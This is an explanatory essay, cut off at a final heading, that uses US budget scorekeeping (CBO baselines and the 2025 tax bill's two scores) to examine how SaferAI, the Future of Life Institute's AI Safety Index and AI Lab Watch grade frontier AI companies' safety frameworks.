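# What budget scorekeepers teach about grading AI safety commitments

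## What do budget scorekeepers do, and what do AI safety frameworks promise?

Budget scorekeepers estimate how proposals would change a government's budget. The best known is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for the US Congress. Its estimate for a bill, called the bill's *score*, can determine whether the bill qualifies for a fast-track process that avoids the Senate filibuster, so politicians have spent decades learning to write bills that score well.

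AI safety frameworks are much newer than budget scorekeeping. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, publishes one to explain how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from those models. Outside groups have begun to grade these documents, and a developer has some of the same reasons as a legislator to want a good mark with little effort. No grader is known to use the rules of budget scoring, so whether those rules would help is a matter of argument. The comparison is also limited because budget scores are in dollars, while catastrophic risk has no agreed unit.

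### How a score is made

CBO's analysts score a bill as written, making no allowance for what its sponsors meant or how a later Congress might amend it, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). They measure the bill against a *baseline*, a projection of spending and revenue without it. CBO uses a current-law baseline, which assumes that laws take effect and expire as written, and Congress has put some of the rules for building it into statute. Whether to assume instead that expiring policies will continue is a long-running dispute. The score is the difference between the budget with the proposal and the budget without it over the *budget window*, a period that is usually ten years in the United States.

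Suppose a federal grant costs $10 billion this year and grows by $1 billion a year under current law. A bill would freeze it at $10 billion.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | … | Year 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | 12 | … | 20 | 155 |
| With the bill | 10 | 10 | … | 10 | 100 |
| Difference | −1 | −2 | … | −10 | −55 |

The bill scores as a saving of $55 billion, although spending on the grant never drops below this year's level. A comparison with this year's spending would show no saving. Tax estimates work the same way. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2019), who estimate the revenue effects of tax bills for Congress, measure a proposal against the receipts they expect under present law, not against receipts in earlier years.

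Analysts also allow for changes in behaviour. If the freeze pushed some recipients onto another federal programme, costing half a billion dollars a year, the saving would shrink to $50 billion. A conventional estimate includes such responses but holds the size of the economy fixed. *Dynamic scoring* adds the proposal's predicted effects on the whole economy. CBO includes those effects in the estimates Congress uses to enforce its budget rules only when Congress directs it to. Both kinds of estimate are uncertain, and CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

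The main purpose of a CBO score is to rank proposals, according to Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed the agency from 2003 to 2005. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, he rejects the common practice of judging scores as forecasts. CBO freezes its baseline early in the yearly cycle so that every proposal meets the same benchmark, even if the economy turns in the meantime. Congress should be able to learn that A costs more than B without hearing a month later that B costs more than A. Freezing the baseline makes scores less accurate, and Holtz-Eakin concedes that the last scores of a long-running bill can be "well divorced from reality". In 2020, however, CBO issued a new baseline after the pandemic struck, because it made no sense to score a stimulus bill of some $2.5 trillion against a projection that contained no recession. Holtz-Eakin says the agency consults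 the budget committees before taking such a step.

Scoring also takes judgement, not just a computer model. Holtz-Eakin recalls having to estimate the cost of a federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which depended on an unknown attack, at an unknown time and place, with an unknown weapon. No model existed, so CBO staff read the research on past terrorist events and used their judgement to produce a number. His account doesn't show whether that number was good. People who grade AI safety face a similar problem, but without the long record that exists for terrorism.

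### Four fiscal bodies

Congress created CBO in 1974 so that lawmakers would no longer depend on the executive branch for budget figures, after President Nixon had refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated. CBO scores proposed laws. By law, it must produce an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it publishes about a thousand estimates a year. It makes no policy recommendations. Its estimates are advisory, and the House and Senate Budget Committees enforce the budget rules. CBO uses the term "scorekeeper" only for those committees, but people commonly use it for those who produce the numbers.

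The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation also score proposed laws, and the Budget Act makes their figures the official ones for all tax legislation, so CBO must use them. Budget resolutions require the staff to give a single dollar figure, not a range. When Congress makes a drafting error in a tax law and later corrects it, the staff give the correction no score because, in their view, their first estimate already reflected what Congress intended. Unlike CBO's rule of taking text as written, this convention puts Congress's intent ahead of the literal text.

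The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, mainly produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets. It also scrutinises the government's costings of new tax and welfare measures, but it can legally consider only the policies of the government in office, so it does not cost the opposition's plans.

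The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) produces official forecasts too. Since the 1986 election, it has also calculated the effects of manifestos that parties choose to submit. This exercise comes closest to grading safety frameworks, because CPB is scoring promises from organisations that volunteered for the test.

### What a safety framework contains

AI safety frameworks have many names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework", and vary considerably in length and detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes them as corporate policies that outline a company's risk management and justify how it keeps risk acceptable. Most of what matters to a grader falls into four categories.

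A framework first names the risks it covers, typically help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. Developers can change the list. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 added sabotage by AI models and removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining the removal, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

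The framework next sets *capability thresholds*, the levels of model ability that require stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Stelling and colleagues sort the protections, called *safeguards*, into security against theft of the model; filters, monitoring and other measures against misuse; and processes that supply positive evidence of safety where the other measures are not enough. Finally, decision rules set out who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, who checks that judgement, and what the company does if the safeguards are not ready.

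Frameworks pair thresholds with safeguards in if-then commitments. One might read, "If our tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then we will not release it until our filters block that help and our security can keep thieves from copying the model." This leaves open which tests count, how much help is too much, and how good the filters must be. Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to settle these questions with measurable indicators for both thresholds and safeguards, derived from a stated risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. They also want the company to commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. Actual frameworks often fall short of this and use discretionary language such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

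### Where frameworks came from

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections as models became more capable and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. The idea spread through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to publish their own frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories, but Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, and Williams and Freund give the same total in 2026.

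Anthropic has since changed the original model. Version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment and turned several of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund accept much of that reasoning and note that the company kept its existing safeguards. They also point to a footnote in the earlier versions that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so the pause commitment was not unconditional.

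### What the law now requires

Four legal regimes now lean on these documents, and as of December 2026 two of them are in force.

The European Union is further along. Providers of the most advanced models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market, but it describes technical dialogue with companies as its first tool. A provider can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires it to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and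 Meta did not sign.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.law). A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues caution that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

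New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date for both the framework duty and the audits. A grader who credited a developer today for submitting to an Illinois audit would be more than a year early.

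The three state laws share most of their definitions. They reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws if enacted, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

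To meet its statutory obligations, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A grader has to say which document a grade refers to, because a promise may appear in one but be legally binding only in the other.

### The author of the text

These laws require a framework and list the topics it must address, but they leave most of the content to the developer. SB 53, for example, requires a company to describe its own thresholds. CSIS finds this typical of the bills that pass: those that mirrored industry practice became law, more demanding ones failed, and legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and New York texts before they became final. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.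 But if the law fines a company for breaking its own framework, the company has an incentive to promise little and to word its promises loosely.

Budget scorekeepers face this problem too, because legislators write the text on which they are judged, and they do much of the drafting with the scorekeeper's help. Members of Congress sent the Joint Committee on Taxation 2,328 requests in 2022 and 8,612 in 2013, the peak year. Most were for revenue estimates, and the staff keep every request confidential. CBO likewise gives committees preliminary estimates, and an earlier edition of its *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* acknowledges that members sometimes modify a proposal in response before making it public. A committee can use these estimates to remove a clause that costs more than expected, or to find wording that improves the score but barely changes the policy.

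Developers control more of the scoring process than legislators do. A member of Congress writes the bill, but CBO builds the baseline and estimates the bill's budgetary effects. A developer typically writes the framework, sets the thresholds, tests the model and decides whether it has crossed them. Under Anthropic's new arrangements, the company sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund write that it will for now "effectively be grading its own homework". An outside grader who reads only the published framework has no baseline to compare it with and has to rely on the developer's own assessment.

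## Who grades AI safety frameworks now, and what do the grades measure?

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation that specialises in risk management, reads safety frameworks closely and gives each one a percentage score. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gives each company letter grades on six subjects, including its safety framework. Until September 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman maintained AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scored what AI companies were doing to prevent catastrophes. All three put Anthropic first and give no company a good mark. They disagree about the other companies, sometimes widely, because they measure different things.

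### Early attempts

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues, appeared a year after the first framework. It proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, in three groups. The effectiveness criteria cover whether a framework would reduce catastrophic risk, and grades on them depend partly on the evidence behind its thresholds, tests and safeguards. The adherence criteria cover whether the company will do what it has written, including how difficult that would be. The assurance criteria cover whether outsiders can check, which requires them to understand what the commitments entail. Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies.

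SaferAI published its first ratings of AI companies in 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains the ratings, which ran up to five. A four counted as strong, and every company scored well below that. For that round, SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including research papers and test reports. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has been more cautious. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks but doesn't score them.

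### How SaferAI arrives at a percentage

In SaferAI's study of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues grade them against an ideal. They turned a model of risk management that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking into 65 criteria, each with a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words. A framework can satisfy it with a written scenario or with a figure for each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of money for cyberattacks.

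The researchers then mark each criterion on a fixed scale. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. Sparse detail earns 25%, a structured approach with important gaps 50%, substantial detail 75%, comprehensive treatment 90%, and exemplary treatment 100%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Where two practices serve the same purpose, such as testing by the company and testing by outsiders, the researchers sometimes count only the better one. One researcher did the initial marking for three of the study's four parts, another did it for the fourth, and two more checked every mark for consistency. They published all 780 marks with quotations and reasons, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

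The last step is to combine the marks. The study gives equal weight to its four dimensions, which are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each dimension, the researchers weight each item by how important they think it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's marks from July 2025, and its figures for two companies show the arithmetic.

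| Risk identification, July 2025 | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 40% | 18% | 13% |
| Looking for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 40% | 25% | 69% |
| Score for the dimension | | 17% | 33% |

Meta's 33% is a weighted sum, 0.4 × 13 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 69, in which 69 is its mark for risk modelling. Its lead came entirely from that mark, which was high because Meta's framework lays out concrete scenarios in which a model helps to cause a catastrophe. In the later study, Meta's mark for modelling was 41%, and its lead over Google DeepMind on the whole dimension had shrunk to one point.

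Risk modelling makes up 40% of a dimension worth a quarter of the total, so it accounts for a tenth of a company's overall score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the matching weights for governance. A protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model counts for about 1.6% of the total (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter). There are arguments for both weights, since a company can't manage a risk it hasn't thought through, and governance has many parts. But someone who cared most about the decision to release a model would choose different weights.

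Overall scores in the study run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less. Stelling and colleagues anticipate the objection that their standard is impossible for a young industry to meet, so they combined the highest marks that any company received on each criterion. A company that matched all of those marks would score 54%, three times the median.

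The 54% is good evidence that most companies could write a better framework, because some competitor has already written each of the better passages. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody knows whether one company could carry out all those provisions together, and the study only assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk. The figure also varies by subject. The combined best practice reaches 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from other industries. It reaches only 39% on risk analysis, so even the best existing passages fall far short of what SaferAI wants.

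### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a letter

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth and latest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, first chose nine companies and 37 indicators. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

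Seven outside experts received the evidence and used written scales to grade the domains that matched their expertise. In current harms, for example, an A means no meaningful safety failures and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. The indicators had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided how much each one mattered within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, using the American system in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero.

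Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and Mistral got the lowest, an F. The table shows the institute's grades beside the percentages from Stelling and colleagues. A dash means the grader did not cover the company.

| Company | SaferAI study, framework | Index, framework | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
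| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | no framework | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D− | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | no framework | F | F (0.33) |

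The institute grades OpenAI a C overall in its table but a C+ in one sentence of its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

The two sets of framework grades are only partly independent. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI's four dimensions and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did all the grading. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had worked separately from the start.

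Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D− grades even though neither company has published a framework. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams, and companies without a framework could also gain a little by signing general safety commitments. For nearly half of the companies in the index, then, the grade in this column is not an assessment of a document.

Letting reviewers set their own weights also makes it hard to explain why a grade has changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C for its framework. A year later Anthropic got a B−, although it had meanwhile dropped its pause commitment and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have thought other changes made up for it. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports and a yearly outside review,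 and the panel praised the detail of its thresholds and threat models. A change in the panel could also have raised the grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell why the grade rose.

SaferAI's fixed weights avoid that problem, and for ranking frameworks they are closer to how a budget scorekeeper works. If each CBO analyst could decide how much a tax cut mattered, the scores of different bills would be hard to compare. But a company can write its framework to match a fixed checklist, and a reviewer with discretion can still give such a framework a low grade.

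### Why the same company gets different grades

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues note the discrepancy and attribute it mainly to scope. They graded only what a framework commits a company to do, while AI Lab Watch also gave credit for research and for tests a company had already run.

The category scores support them. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 version, in which Google DeepMind scored 21%, had seven categories. The last column below is the difference between the companies' scores multiplied by the category's weight.

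| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
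| Overall | | 21% | 5% | 16 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for about 70% of the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. Both categories give credit for work a company has done, nearly all of which SaferAI's study leaves out. The weights hardly matter. Google DeepMind scored higher in every category, so it would have outscored Meta under any weights, and counting all seven categories equally would have given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 4%.

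In SaferAI's study, by contrast, the order depends on the weights. Meta leads by one point on identifying risks, six on analysing them and three on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by seven on treating them. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead by 22% to 21%. SaferAI's result is therefore safer to read as a tie. Even a tie is surprising given the AI Lab Watch figures, but the wording of the two frameworks explains much of it. Meta describes its threat scenarios and its monitoring of released models in more detail, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

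Stelling and colleagues give good reasons for looking only at frameworks. A research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended attempts to find unknown dangers in its models, but a grader can't tell from the paper whether the practice continues. Large companies also publish more than small ones, so counting every document would favour them. These reasons support separating promises from conduct, but a reader choosing between Meta and Google DeepMind probably cares about both.

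Graders also work from different evidence. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention internal reporting channels or protection against retaliation, but the company sent the Future of Life Institute its internal whistleblowing policy through the survey. The institute's reviewers could therefore consider a policy that was unavailable to SaferAI's researchers, who confined themselves to the framework.

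SaferAI's study also graded an older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2.2, from May 2025) than the institute's reviewers had (3.2, from April 2026). The reviewers also had Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Meta and Google DeepMind issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026 too. According to the institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the percentages in the table above should be read as results from the earlier round.

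The grading criteria can affect a score more than any of this. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, once scored companies' safety policies and gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind had not yet published a framework, which lost it marks in the section on responsible scaling, but it did well elsewhere. Two other graders have since given it about 20%, but they used different criteria, so the lower scores don't show that the company became less safe.

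*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced the redesigned AI Lab Watch, and one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman had already admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and called the site mostly a collection of information, but still thought the numbers were much better than nothing. SaferAI's marks are easier to interpret because each step on the scale has a definition, but the total is harder to interpret. A framework score of 34% does not mean that a company is twice as safe as one with a score of 17%, whereas CBO expects a bill it scores at $34 billion to cost twice as much as one it scores at $17 billion.

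### What the graders cannot check

Stelling and colleagues say that they assess frameworks at face value. They produce a *face-value score*, a grade that credits a commitment as written without checking whether it is in force or whether the company keeps it. Such a score underrates careful companies that write little down and overrates careless ones that write a great deal. The study gives the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share the results of its model tests and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A grade based on the framework alone would not reveal this lapse.

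The study also checks only whether a commitment is present and doesn't assess its quality. A company can earn marks for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. Anthropic's policy says its yearly outside review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer will establish whether Anthropic followed its steps without necessarily assessing whether those steps made the models safer.

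SaferAI's researchers grade only a framework's text, while CBO uses a bill's text to estimate the bill's effects. A budget office that worked like SaferAI would grade bills on how fully they described their savings. Grading the text is useful because a framework with nothing definite in it can't be enforced or even broken. But SaferAI's percentage doesn't estimate how much a framework reduces risk, which would be the equivalent of the dollar figure in a budget score.

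The Future of Life Institute looks beyond the text of companies' frameworks, but its staff cannot verify individual claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful, which the institute calls a significant limitation. They also can't easily tell a secretive company from a negligent one. For instance, developers rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks.

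The survey was supposed to fill some of these gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Those five also took the first five places, though fifth-placed Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Answering may also raise a company's grade, because it gives reviewers something to credit and because completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from the grades how much each one matters.

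Both methods involve judgement. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, which matters when the median score is 18%. They had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The institute concedes that its reviewers' backgrounds shape their grades, and Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI.

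Mistral has a more basic objection to the index. It told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. Mistral has a point that some of the controls are up to those businesses, but that does not explain why it has no published framework despite signing the Seoul commitments, which called for one.

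None of these grades measures how a model behaves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the index does not certify any particular product as safe. Others now measure behaviour directly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Good behaviour in such tests would not prove that a company could contain a catastrophic risk. But if models from companies with high-scoring frameworks behaved no better than other models, there would be less reason to assume, as SaferAI's study does, that a better framework means less risk.

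## What should a commitment be compared with?

SaferAI grades safety frameworks against an ideal drawn from other dangerous industries. Developers often prefer a more lenient comparison, which measures how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. The two comparisons can give opposite answers about the same model. Budget scorekeepers are familiar with this problem. In 2025, changing the baseline shifted the score of one US tax bill by about $3.8 trillion, turning a large increase in the deficit into a reduction.

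### One tax bill, two scores

In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for individuals, but most of those cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. The Republican majority wanted to make them permanent through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A *current-law baseline* assumes that the cuts expire as written, so revenue jumps in 2026 and extending them costs money. A *current-policy baseline* assumes that they continue, so extending them appears to cost nothing. The choice of baseline changed the estimated cost of the extension by about $4 trillion over 2025 to 2034, according to Brookings' *What are budget baselines*.

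CBO scored the Senate's bill both ways. In the table below, the right-hand column comes from the estimate that the Congressional Budget Office (2025) published on 28 June. The left-hand column comes from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, which restated that estimate on a current-law basis. (The committee is a think tank that campaigns for lower deficits.)

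| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034, $ billion | Current-law baseline | Senate chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance title (taxes and Medicaid) | +3,466 | −295 |
| All other titles | −213 | −213 |
| Whole bill | +3,253 | −508 |

The whole gap is in the Finance title and arises because the second baseline treats 26 provisions of the 2017 act as already extended. CBO's own current-law estimate, published a day later, also came to nearly $3.3 trillion. The version that became law on 4 July was slightly more expensive, at $3,394 billion (Congressional Budget Office, 2025).

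News reports disagreed about whether the smaller figure was a cost or a saving. Dillard (2025), in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says*, described the bill as "costing $507.6 billion" on the current-policy baseline. Another version of the same story, Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), has "saving" instead. CBO's table shows that "saving" is correct. Its heading defines a minus sign as a decrease, and the entry for the deficit is −507,621 million dollars, because spending falls by $1,336 billion and revenue by only $829 billion. But this saving is relative to a baseline that assumes the tax cuts have already been renewed. As the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget explained, the bill would add about $500 billion less to the deficit than a simple extension of all the expiring cuts.

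With the bill in force, the Treasury has to borrow the same amount and CBO projects the same national debt, whichever baseline the Senate prefers. The baseline only determines how much of that debt people attribute to the bill.

### Who chose the baseline

Section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 (*2 USC 907*) sets the rules for CBO's baseline. In general, CBO must assume that tax and benefit laws "operate in the manner specified in those laws". But it assumes that spending programmes continue after the law behind them expires if they cost more than $50 million a year and date from August 1997 or earlier. It does the same for excise taxes that feed a trust fund, and it assumes that annual appropriations continue and grow with inflation. No such exception covers temporary income tax cuts, so CBO assumes they end on schedule.

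But section 257 doesn't control the estimates that the Senate uses to enforce its own rules. Section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act leaves those to the Budget Committee. Its chairman in 2025 was Lindsey Graham, a Republican who wanted the tax cuts to be permanent. That year's budget resolution let Graham adjust the baseline to reflect current tax policy, and he did.

This choice determined whether the bill's Finance title met two limits. Under the Byrd rule, a bill on the fast track that avoids the filibuster cannot increase deficits after the budget window, and the budget resolution let the Finance Committee add no more than $1.5 trillion within it. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the title complied. CBO's director, Swagel (2025), replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that it broke both limits on CBO's regular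 baseline, adding nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034 and more afterwards. In two footnotes, Swagel added that it broke neither on the chairman's baseline. If CBO's regular baseline had applied, Republicans would have had to rewrite large parts of the bill, as The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling* explains.

The Senate settled the question on 30 June. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that the Republican leader, John Thune, raised the objection against his own party's bill, which gave the presiding officer the chance to reject the objection. The presiding officer ruled that the Senate had to rely on the Budget Committee's figures and that he would find a violation only if the committee's chairman asserted one. In practice, this let the chairman, one of the bill's leading supporters, decide whether it broke the limit. Democrats forced two votes on such rulings and lost both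 53 to 47.

### The case for the chairman's baseline

Supporters argued that a current-policy baseline matches what taxpayers experience. Households had paid the lower rates for years and would have felt a tax increase when they expired. Senator Mike Crapo complained that under a current-law baseline, Congress causes a deficit if it merely declines to raise taxes.

They also complained about unfairness, with some justification. Brookings' *How low can you go* explains that the official baseline assumes temporary tax cuts end, while appropriations, which Congress usually enacts for a few years at most, continue and rise with inflation. A party that favours tax cuts therefore has to account for renewing its policies, while a party that favours spending often does not. Senate Democrats called it false that spending programmes operate on a current-policy baseline. Section 257 partly supports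 both sides, since it assumes that large older programmes continue but leaves the treatment of newer ones to the budget committees or the White House budget office. The asymmetry is a good reason to amend section 257, but an amendment would bind both parties on every later bill, whereas Graham's adjustment helped one bill that was already on its way to the floor.

Graham also cited precedents: a farm bill in 2008, money for the preschool programme Head Start in 2022, and the extension of the Bush tax cuts in 2012. Merkley answered that no chairman had ever set such a baseline for a fast-track bill. The 2012 example is weaker than it sounds because, according to Senate Democrats, the estimate Congress used for enforcement put the cost of that extension at $3.9 trillion. The Bush and Obama administrations had made current-policy baselines familiar by using them in budget presentations, as Driessen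 (2025) recounts in *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making*. So there was ample precedent for presenting the lower cost, but much less for using it to decide whether a bill had kept to its limit.

### The case against it

The problem is that switching baselines let Congress avoid ever counting the cost of extending the individual tax cuts. Republicans gave the cuts an end date in 2017 because they could not fit permanent ones within the Byrd rule, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer*, a partisan document. The end date kept the cost of the later years out of the 2017 score, and the current-policy baseline then kept it out of the 2025 score. Scorekeepers would have counted that cost in the 2025 score if they had used current law both times, or in the 2017 score, at least for the years within its ten-year window, if they had treated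 temporary tax cuts as permanent both times.

The 2025 baseline treated parts of the same bill differently. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Senate Proposes $4.2 Trillion of Tax Cuts* notes that lawmakers told the scorekeeper to assume that existing tax policies would continue but new ones would not. Extending the 2017 tax cuts therefore appeared to cost nothing, and the new tax breaks for tips and overtime looked cheap because they ran only to 2028. On this mixed basis, the Finance Committee put the cost of its first draft of the tax provisions at $441 billion. Measured against current law, the think tank's estimate was $4.2 trillion, or $4.8 trillion if the temporary breaks became permanent.

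In February, a group of budget experts warned against letting lawmakers do this. The letter by Ritz and Hoagland (2025), in *Budget Experts Across Partisan Divides Agree*, argued that enforcing a budget is pointless "if Congress gets to pick the score it wants". The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Experts Push Back on Current Policy Switch* lists signatories from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Manhattan Institute. Their range of political views matters because most of the other critics were Democrats who opposed the bill anyway. Driessen worries that policymakers could next order a "boutique" baseline for any proposal they like.

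CBO had to use the chairman's baseline, but it could publish another estimate alongside that one. The law prescribes how CBO constructs its own baseline, and the Senate had authorised the chairman to ask for a different one, so CBO produced both estimates and named the baseline in each title. It explained the 26 assumed extensions in the notes. Crapo played down the current-law estimate that Merkley had wanted by telling the Senate that CBO always gives members the scores they ask for, but that applies equally to the estimate that Graham had wanted.

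Publishing both had a limited effect. The larger figure made the headlines, and anyone who wanted to could reconcile the two. But the ruling was based on the smaller figure, and the bill passed. If AI developers and graders copy only the practice of publishing two numbers, they should expect an informed public and not much more. They would also have to agree beforehand which number counts when a company decides whether to release a model.

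### When current law is the flattering baseline
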